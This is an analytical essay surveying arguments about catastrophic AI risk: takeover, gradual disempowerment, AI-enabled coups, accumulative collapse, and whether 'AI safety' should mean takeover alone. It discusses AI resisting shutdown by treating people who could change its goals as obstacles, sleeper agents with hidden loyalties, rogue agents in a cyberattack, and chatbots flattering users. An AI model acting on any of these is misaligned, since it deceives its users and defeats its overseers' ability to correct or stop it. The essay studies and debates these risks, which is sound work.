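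They therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning one that might turn out, on investigation, to be zero. The asteroid YR4 was a risk of this kind. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the true chance was either zero or 100 percent, and further measurements settled which. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation would probably not tell us whether it will happen. A speculative risk isn't necessarily small, and it would have been a mistake to ignore the asteroid before the astronomers had finished measuring.

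Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned about the risks of people and organizations using AI for their own ends. These risks include mass surveillance, growing inequality, concentration of power and the decline of democracy. They think these risks are unlikely to be existential but "still extremely serious", and class them as non-catastrophic. That label is debatable, because if AI helped a dictatorship last for generations, most people would call it a catastrophe even if nobody died. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) raises a further difficulty, that present harms may make other existential risks worse. For instance, a country whose citizens no longer believed any public information would probably handle a pandemic badly.

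The 2025 essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it needs a separate analysis. That is reasonable in an essay of limited length, but it means its relatively calm overall view does not cover some of the most obvious ways AI could contribute to mass death.

Their policy follows from where they see the danger. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks, over nonproliferation, which means restricting who can have powerful AI. Many of their proposals, such as protecting whistleblowers and building early-warning systems, would help whatever AI turns out to be. They would rely on controlling dangerous materials and equipment to protect against bioweapons. They also want powerful models to be widely available, partly so that a few companies or governments don't control them all. They admit that this could make a superintelligence, if one is possible, harder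 to contain, and they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

Kapoor and Narayanan revised some of this after the Hugging Face incident. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they still deny that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, and they want society to identify specific risks and defend against each one. They now consider cyberattack the urgent one, because agents can carry it out autonomously. In 2025 they had written that automated searches for software flaws tended to favour defenders, but by September 2026 they thought it plausible that agents would upset that balance. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in controlling agents, military AI and biological risks.

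They concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This concession is significant because the argument about the paperclip robot depends on organizations being careful. They answer that the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were "still far from causing serious harm", and that the public reacted fiercely. This supports their expectation that warnings will come early, but companies could still ignore them.

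AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's theory, including the idea that people can control advanced systems without aligning them. Narayanan and Kapoor's denial of takeover is also conditional. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through AI recursively improving itself.

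Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, draws a more worrying conclusion from similar premises. He thinks the unreliability of today's agents protects people from a sudden takeover for now. But companies will want to make AI reliable, and most ways of doing so involve rebuilding human work around it. Waymo's driverless cars, for example, began in a restricted part of suburban Phoenix with predictable weather and new roads on a grid. Skorburg fears this rebuilding more than a rebellion, a worry close to gradual disempowerment. If he is right, AI's unreliability moves the two terms in the probability sum in opposite directions, making takeover less likely and a slower harm more likely.

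### The Noema essay's checkpoints

Three Montreal academics and a Google vice president made a different case in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine Noema in 2023. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suppose for the sake of argument that somebody builds a superintelligence, and ask how it could wipe out humanity. They say species have driven others to extinction by competing for resources, by hunting or overconsumption, or by changing the environment.

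None of these fits AI today. People supply its electricity and chips, so a superintelligence would have a reason to preserve us, just as we have to preserve the plants that make oxygen. It could not hunt us unless somebody gave it control of weapons. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build. Richards and colleagues, like Smith, think AI would need humans until the economy was fully automated. They call each major step towards that a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene.

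Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that the timing matters. Nearly everyone agrees that there are checkpoints before a superintelligence exists, and the call for a six-month pause was arguably an attempt to use one. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which issued the call.) But a superintelligence, being much better than people at planning and persuasion, could earn money on financial markets or manipulate people into helping it. Richards and colleagues had anticipated the point about manipulation, and they recommend teaching people about the manipulation that AI already makes possible and developing software against it. This seems sensible for scams but rather weak against a superhuman persuader.

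Takeover also doesn't require extinction. An AI that depended on people would have a reason to keep them alive, but not necessarily to leave them in charge, just as farmers depend on their cattle but still control them. So the essay gives better reasons to doubt that a rogue AI will soon exterminate humanity than to doubt that it will take over.

The essay says AI could still accidentally contribute to the deaths of "potentially even millions" of people, for instance if a military built it into an autonomous nuclear strike system. It adds that this is more likely with flawed AI than with superintelligent AI. Anyone who cites the essay as evidence that AI is safe has misread it.

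### "More cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk"

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Franzen recounts that Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport answered them on 10 September in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He says that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether it is possible, and that scaling up LLMs alone won't be nearly enough. He dismisses the idea that models will program better versions of themselves as something futurists have repeated since the 1960s. The idea's age is a weak argument against it, especially given how much the technology has changed.

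Newport thinks the belief in superintelligence is dangerous because people who believe that humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do along the way. He compares OpenAI's test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate, hoping one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation challenge. He considers the Hugging Face attack a good example of the harm to expect if the laboratories carry on as they are, which he describes as "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

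Of the writers in this group, Newport comes closest to the no-catastrophe claim. The harms he expects are serious but "entirely avoidable", and much less frightening than extinction. It would still be hard to accuse him of equivocation, because he supports his forecast with an actual attack as well as with his doubts about superintelligence. But a single attack doesn't establish the worst that could happen. A reader commented on the post that swarms of fast agents could exploit small flaws in banking and communications systems before people had time to fix them, and Newport's argument against superintelligence doesn't answer that objection. He is far from complacent about policy, however, since he wants outside intervention against the laboratories.

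David Sacks dismissed predictions of runaway AI in August 2025, and that November he said he feared George Orwell's *1984*, not *The Terminator*. In Orwell's novel, the ruling party watches everyone, rewrites the past and intends to stay in power forever. Taken literally, the comparison means Sacks fears a catastrophe that could be permanent, in which the machines do exactly what their owners want. But people also use "Orwellian" for much milder surveillance and censorship, so the comparison alone doesn't show that he expects anything so extreme.

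### The charge that takeover talk is a distraction

Newport blames talk of superintelligence for making companies reckless. Other critics say it distracts everyone else from AI's present risks. A 2023 editorial in Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Sinha (2026) made the same complaint in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, writing that safety concerns had "completely hijacked popular discourse" that September.

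Richards and colleagues make the most careful case that treating extinction by AI as a global priority takes attention and money from surveillance, biased systems and the effect of AI on workers. They argue that governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers have limited time, and people tend to copy one another in what they pay attention to. They compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, which could end humanity but is so improbable that governments spend relatively little on it. They want research on extinction to continue, but with lower priority than more probable dangers.

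The charge that discussing AI takeover is a distraction assumes that takeover is unlikely, so it can't also be evidence that takeover is unlikely. If AI had a one in five chance of seizing control within ten years, few people would make that charge.

Marcus replied to this kind of ranking in 2023 by writing that sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, but doctors should still work on sepsis. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), Carlini, a security researcher who was then about to join Anthropic, places the dangers on a single spectrum. Phishing at scale needs models little better than those of early 2025, mass unemployment needs considerably better ones, and doom needs better ones still. He wants people who worry about different points on the spectrum to stop fighting each other. His argument addresses their hostility better than the point about finite resources, because putting their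 concerns on one spectrum doesn't give them more money or time.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments, run in 2024, that tested whether stories of extinction reduce people's concern about present harms. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. A second read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how great their impact would be.

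The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference, which would suggest distraction, narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

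This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that a few frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias or job losses. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* goes too far in concluding that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich statement, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Five headlines can't show the effect of years of news coverage. Survey participants can also rate every danger highly, whereas a legislature has time to hear only some bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which mostly worried Richards and colleagues.

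On institutions, Swoboda and colleagues offer examples rather than a controlled test. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Funding for AI ethics organizations had continued. They conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported", though they accept there may be some trade-offs. Their examples show that politicians could attend to present harms while others talked about extinction. But the examples come from 2024 and earlier, before the much louder alarm of September 2026, and they can't show how many more laws on present harms would have passed without the talk of extinction.

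More time and money would not remove every conflict, because some remedies work against each other. Restricting the release of powerful models might help contain a dangerous AI, but Richards and colleagues think it could also obstruct efforts to make AI transparent and to prevent monopolies. Narayanan and Kapoor say much the same about nonproliferation. A legislator who takes both dangers seriously could fund research on each, but would still have to decide whether companies may publish their models.

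## How society could be badly damaged without a rogue AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the harms AI causes without a takeover to be less than catastrophic. Other researchers think some of these harms could be permanent, or could cause civilization to collapse, even if no AI tries to seize power. People might lose influence as AI replaces them, or a small group might use obedient AI to capture a state. Many moderate harms might also together leave society too weak to survive a shock.

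### Losing influence by becoming unnecessary

Economies, governments and cultures give most people at least some of what they want. According to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, this is largely because these systems have always needed people to run them. They make six claims:

1. Large social systems broadly serve human preferences at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
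2. People keep the systems that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
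5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the influence that people have without trying, which is harder to notice than an election. For example, a government has selfish reasons to keep its workers healthy and educated, because no government has ever been able to do without workers.

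Most people can buy things because somebody pays them to work. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, consumer spending made up about 70 percent of American GDP, and labour's share of GDP had stayed near 60 percent for over a century. If AI can also do the work that earlier machines left to people, wages will shrink as a share of income, and what ordinary people want to buy will matter less to producers. This can happen without any company intending it. A firm that insists on human approval of every decision will lose business to a faster one that doesn't, and students will stop learning skills that they expect machines to acquire.

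The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems produce, recommend and even consume much of our culture, a harmful ideology could keep spreading even if it ruined the people who believed it. The closest thing to an example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies imitated Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues admit that it did little harm. The case shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily, but it does not show that such patterns could overwhelm human culture.

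Damage can spread between markets, governments and public opinion through the same connections that people usually expect to limit it, such as government regulation of markets and public pressure on governments. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence policy and public attitudes. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers with AI could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising in favour of more replacement, which would make them richer still.

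### A state that stops needing its citizens

In a democracy that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages, if the government angers its citizens, they can strike or hide their income. Its soldiers and police come from the same population and may refuse to act against it.

Companies then replace most of the workforce with AI. The government makes up the lost tax revenue by taxing the profits of a few dozen firms. People who have lost their jobs can no longer pressure the government by striking. A new power station for data centres will also bring in far more future revenue than a new school.

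To keep people fed, the government pays everyone an income. This is humane and probably popular, but it makes citizens depend on the treasury, which used to depend on them. The policy repairs the damage to people's incomes but gives the state economic leverage over them, which Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden.

Later the government automates the police, and crime falls. The same systems can predict a protest and break it up before it grows, with no human officers who might refuse. Ministers rely on AI systems to explain the law and then to draft new laws, until hardly anyone can read a statute without help. Elections continue, but a party that wants to tax the firms more heavily must now take on the suppliers of the state's revenue, its police systems and much of the country's news. No AI system in this story has disobeyed anyone, and nobody has plotted to abolish democracy.

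A partial precedent is what political scientists call a "rentier state", a country that lives on income such as oil revenue more than on taxing its people. Such states tend to be less answerable to their citizens, though not always. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, but it also went on taxing its people. The precedent may also understate the risk, because even the richest oil state has needed human soldiers and officials, so it doesn't show what happens when a government can do without those as well. Armies may be among the first institutions where this is tested. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to them, pointing out that in an arms race, a commander who kept slower human operators might seem irresponsible.

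Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in the direction of the economy and the state, and strong growth may hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. Even relative disempowerment counts as an existential catastrophe if it is permanent, because the term covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Absolute disempowerment could lead to extinction, since keeping billions of people alive takes a lot of land and energy.

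They call the risk substantial but don't put a number on it. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. That estimate is one person's judgement, and no similar figure can be derived from the six claims.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a stricter test, under which survivors are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to ever regain it. That seems right. The imaginary democracy is in serious trouble once its citizens depend on the treasury, but the trouble becomes existential only when no vote, strike or revolt could reverse it and the same has happened everywhere else.

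By then the outcome might look much like a takeover, with AI systems making most decisions and people unable to stop them. The difference is that people would have handed over the decisions themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes a broader use of the term by Bales, whose discussion of disempowerment through AI takeover includes "disenfranchisement", in which AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future. Someone who denies that a takeover in this broader sense will happen is also denying part of gradual disempowerment.

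### Whether the owners would let it happen

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, questions whether people would lose control if they owned AI systems that did what they wanted. He argues that even if wages vanish, people will still receive income from the capital they own. If AI systems earned wages, they would have nothing to save, because they are easily copied and competition among them would push wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could tax anything left over. Owners could stay competitive without giving up their property by telling their AI to make as much money as possible and not interfering.

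Jan Kulveit answered in the comments that property rights exist only while a state enforces them, so people who live on capital depend heavily on the state's goodwill. Davidson asked why they would depend on it more than they do now. Another commenter, replying on Kulveit's behalf, said that people who lose their savings can still work, but pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. This explains well why people without wages are vulnerable, but it doesn't show that anyone will take their money.

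Most people own little capital, and Davidson agrees that they could lose nearly all their influence. He doubts that presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs, because they are few enough to strike a deal and their AI, if aligned, would warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

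Kulveit replied that formal power is not the same as real power. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in them. AI systems that serve an institution could likewise reduce the person in charge to a figurehead. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power gradually and without noticing. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, which is closer to the usual picture of a takeover.

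Another of the paper's authors replied that leaders might see the danger and accept it, and this seems to me the harder reply for Davidson to answer.

A president might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting the AI do as it pleased afterward with what was left. Rivals would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. Truthful advisers would not prevent this, because nobody would be deceived.

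The outcome of this argument makes little difference to the no-catastrophe claim, because it would still be a societal catastrophe if eight billion people permanently lost their influence while a few hundred kept theirs. Davidson's objection mostly reclassifies gradual disempowerment as power concentration, and he says he sees gradual disempowerment more as a useful lens on power concentration and misalignment than as a separate danger.

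His point about time is more reassuring. A gradual process lets people study it as it happens and respond with the help of AI, so he thinks much of the work can wait. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also notes that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI, and suggests redistributing money to people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues, however, fear that the process would damage the means of correcting it. People could still vote, but their votes would have less influence, and a country that restrained its AI might fall behind those that did not. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that institutions may come to treat human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and remove it, until people can no longer contest what the institutions do.

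Nobody has shown where the point of no return would be. Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds among the questions that need research, and they believe people can still intervene. The timing is uncertain too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that the gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, and a long pause would give institutions time to adapt.

Davidson also tried to make the best case for the theory he was criticizing. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that flatter their users. People come to believe that AI deserves a share of the world's resources, and they dismiss warnings as personal attacks. The systems never seek power, but more than 99 percent of what they produce goes to ends that no human values. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, partly because cultures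 often change as older generations die, which he did not expect to happen in such a future.

### Obedient AI and coups

Davidson worries more about people who want power and use AI to get it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators need other people, and that soldiers and officials can refuse to cooperate. Mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be. If machines replace the soldiers, a coup may need only one person's order. The army would not have to be fully automated, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

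An AI's loyalty to a leader could be open. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a crisis, and the developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order.

The head of an AI company might also order its AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to their successors until some of them ended up in the army. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their aims until they can act on them, but in 2025 such deception was basic and easy to discover. A small group might not even need the military robots a state had already deployed, if it alone had access to superhuman skill in designing weapons and could secretly build its own force.

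None of this requires misalignment. The robots do exactly what the person giving the orders wants, and making them more faithful to that person would make the coup easier. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues more generally that an AGI that faithfully pursues human goals gives extraordinary power to whichever humans control it. Developers who fear an AI takeover want AI that reliably obeys, while preventing a coup requires AI that sometimes refuses, even when a general insists that the order is legal. These aims do conflict, but less than they seem to, because a robot that refuses to surround the parliament, as a good soldier would, is not seizing power itself.

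Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and having outsiders check it for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers, so that no single person can direct enough machines to seize power. A determined leader could remove some of these protections, but the protections might prevent an opportunity to seize power from arising.

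Once in power, the plotters could replace even their own supporters with machines and perhaps rule indefinitely, so this route could end in permanent catastrophe. It could also end in an AI takeover if the AI were secretly misaligned and overthrew the plotters after the coup.

The whole argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts and can run robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought says this is far beyond the AI of 2025, so the argument is a reason to worry about later systems, and someone who says only that today's AI is safe can accept all of it. Armies' caution about machines that could turn on the government might also prove stronger than the competition between them.

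Slower ways of concentrating power need less advanced technology. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that democracies now decline more often because elected leaders expand their own powers than because of classic coups, and that digital surveillance helps those in office suppress opposition. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says AI has made surveillance much cheaper, and mentions predictive policing systems in several American cities. It blames AI for extending authoritarian practices, not for inventing them.

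A company can also gain political power unintentionally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how this could happen if governments come to depend on the company's AI for critical operations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that, at the extreme, almost all global power could end up with one country, company or even person. Cheap surveillance falls far short of that, but it makes resistance harder at every later stage of the concentration of power.

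### Small harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a catastrophe that ends without anyone or anything in charge, unlike gradual disempowerment or a coup. She distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as an attack by a superintelligence, that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under the accumulative hypothesis, which describes the catastrophe with nobody in charge, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

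The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A local failure spreads through connections, as when one power station goes down and overloads others. Feedback can then amplify it. For example, a government that increases surveillance may provoke resistance, which it answers with more surveillance. Each round leaves the system less able to absorb the next problem. Eventually it reaches a threshold at which a disturbance it would once have survived breaks it.

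Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals have used household devices to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse. People who no longer trust the authorities or one another riot when they need to cooperate, and governments busy with their own emergencies can't organize a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. If society had not already been weakened, the same blackout might have caused serious but temporary harm.

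One objection is that humanity has recovered from the collapse of civilizations before. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most economies recovered from it, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. Interconnection also allows undamaged regions to help damaged ones. The step from a severe collapse to a permanent one is therefore the weakest part of her argument. The no-catastrophe claim would be false even without that step, because a worldwide collapse that took fifty years to repair would be a catastrophe by any ordinary standard.

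Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity a strength because it matches the real world, and she calls for simulations and for monitoring that would detect when society was approaching a threshold. This research programme is reasonable, but until it produces results, her scenario shows how a collapse could happen and gives little indication of how likely it is.

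The two gradual theories also predict different symptoms. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society gets visibly worse before it breaks down, so stable markets and working institutions would be some evidence against it. They would be much weaker evidence against relative disempowerment, in which the economy may boom while people lose control of it.

### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Most of these arguments concern the future, but researchers have begun to look for small-scale disempowerment in how people use chatbots now. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

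They count people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not their own, or their actions go against their values. Transcripts seldom show what somebody values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these things to happen. A small AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

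Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort a user's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At a hypothetical hundred million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000 daily. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in some domains than in others:

| Subject of conversation | Share with moderate or severe potential |
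|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Society and culture | about 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Software development | below 1% |

Software development made up about 40 percent of all use, which helps explain why the overall rates were low.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had been realized. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018 percent, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Some had sent messages written by the chatbot and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

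In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why. The models had changed, but the people leaving ratings may have changed too, or become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. Davidson's argument relies on powerful people wanting AI that tells them the truth, but at least some ordinary users seem to like being told that they are right. A president with a staff of analysts may be more likely to choose truthful AI, but presidents have also employed flatterers.

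Both of the study's samples come from one company's chatbot, and the larger one covers a single week. The researchers looked at each conversation in isolation and used the company's own models to rate it. A larger difficulty is drawing conclusions about society from data on individuals. A bookkeeper who loses her job to software has lost economic leverage even if no chatbot ever misled her, and a man whom a chatbot has convinced that his neighbours are spying on him still has his vote. The rates also don't show whether individual errors add up. A chatbot that misleads a million people in different directions may have little effect on an election, but the effect could be large if it nudges them all the same way, even though no single conversation would count as severe.

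Sharma and colleagues suggest one way the two levels could connect. Before people compete with autonomous AI, they will probably compete with other people who use AI. If the AI users win because they are faster, but their work reflects their values less faithfully, then a growing share of important work will fail to reflect what people want. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the gradual disempowerment scenario is more permanent and structural than anything they measured. Testing it would require data about institutions. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much democratic procedures still influence what governments do.

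## The dispute among those who warn: is "AI risk" takeover alone or every catastrophe?

People who fear a coup or a slow loss of influence often say they work on "AI risk" or "AI safety", and so do people who fear only that a superintelligent machine will kill everyone. When one of them calls AI risk high or low, a listener may not know which danger they mean.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In a talk that November, he said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström (2024) retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and explains the difference as mostly one of emphasis. AI ethics deals mainly with harms from present technology, such as bias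 and deepfakes, while AI safety deals mainly with what happens once AI can rival humanity for control. That description makes AI safety mostly about takeover, but people in AI safety disagree about whether it should be.

### The case for a narrow meaning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which influenced the field from early on, concentrates on a single danger. MIRI's *The Problem* is an introduction to the threat from artificial superintelligence, or AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including science and war. The argument runs roughly like this:

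1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. An AI that can finish long, difficult projects has to keep pursuing its goals and find ways around obstacles. People who might change its goals or switch it off are obstacles.
3. Developers can't reliably give an AI the goals they want, because training shapes its behaviour without showing them what is going on inside.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would take the energy and materials that people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it.

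MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

Critics dispute several of these steps, but anyone who accepts them has good reason to keep this danger separate from the others, because it needs a different remedy. The danger from misuse and coups depends heavily on who controls the AI. MIRI thinks nobody would control a superintelligence, so it wouldn't matter whether a company, an army, a democracy or a dictatorship built it. Trial and error made cars and planes safer, but the first serious mistake with a superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. MIRI therefore wants a worldwide halt, and thinks the research needed to resume safely might take generations.

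Few other dangers call for anything like that. A government could ban deepfakes, audit hiring software for bias and make companies liable for their chatbots' advice. It could then truthfully say it had acted on AI risk, even though it had done nothing to delay superintelligence. Some remedies even conflict. Forethought wants armies to have several AI suppliers, but MIRI sees every additional laboratory that can build advanced AI as another chance of disaster.

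In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), Nate Soares of MIRI, posting as So8res, objects to the word "safety". He complains that people hear it as a demand never to take risks, or think the field could succeed by building an AGI that is safe because it is useless. He prefers to say he works on "alignment". When he calls an AGI "safe", he means that deploying it carries no more than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

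Soares took this bar from Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. For Soares it marks a stage in research, not a level of danger he would accept, though it sounds absurdly low. He compares the problem to finding a circuit that gives the right answer. Once engineers have one that is right 51 percent of the time, they can probably make it much more reliable. He thinks anyone who got a really powerful AGI under the bar would have solved most of the problem. The AGI has to be powerful because weak systems that won't destroy the world already exist.

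Taken literally, his definition doesn't match the narrow view very well, because it counts deaths whatever their cause. Under this definition, an obedient AGI that would probably help a terrorist kill two billion people is unsafe, but one that was certain to rule humanity forever without killing anybody is safe.

*Levels of Doom* discusses that second possibility, in which humanity survives but AI runs the world. Some people call this doom, while others expect it to be about as good as any future they could hope for. The essay recommends distinguishing extinction from disempowerment, because people who expect AI to keep humans alive will dismiss an argument about extinction, even when much of the same reasoning applies to disempowerment.

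All this shows that takeover by a superintelligence needs its own name, and that extinction may need another, but not that either should have the most general one. If takeover is so important because it would be enormous and permanent, a dictatorship that used obedient AI to last forever would seem to qualify too.

### The case for a broad meaning

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for a much broader meaning. They are philosophers who use conceptual engineering, a method of working out what a concept ought to mean given what people need it for. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This covers bias, loss of privacy and economic harm as well as terrorism and rogue agents. It excludes some work in the ethics of AI, such as work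 on justice for people whom AI has already harmed and on using AI to improve political representation.

Many researchers would probably accept this definition if asked. But Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people think they are using from the one that guides their decisions. Wikipedia's entry is a small example of the difference. It defines AI safety as preventing "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences", then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the narrower idea the Catastrophic Conception, under which AI safety is about catastrophes from future systems. They also reject an Engineering Conception, which would limit the field to work that uses the methods of safety engineering. That would exclude philosophical work on whether AI agents would seek power, though such work is about as central to the field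 as any.

They want the concept to explain why the field's main projects belong together and to help reduce the harm that AI causes.

For the first job, they point out that much of the central research isn't specific to catastrophe. Testing whether a model can resist attempts to trick it matters for small harms and large ones alike. Language models can produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training data contained both. Some possible catastrophes, such as the permanent loss of democracy, are larger versions of harms that researchers already study.

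For the second job, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, one organized around each conception. The first chooses projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, and governments consult its experts on the same basis. The second automatically gives low priority to present harms, and the third does the same to anything that isn't engineering. They conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm. They add that the Catastrophic Conception favours researchers who describe their work in terms of future systems, even when others have run much the same experiments. It could also let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

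They anticipate the worry that research on catastrophes would suffer. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect that it doesn't.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the first community is defined as always picking the projects that can be expected to prevent the most harm, so no rival could do better. Real funders can't calculate which projects those are, especially for an event that has never happened, and may drift towards results they can measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. MIRI could reply that this is why a broad field would neglect superintelligence. The argument from continuity also works better for misuse than for takeover, since the common origin of hate speech and bomb recipes is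 weak evidence about whether an AI agent would resist being switched off.

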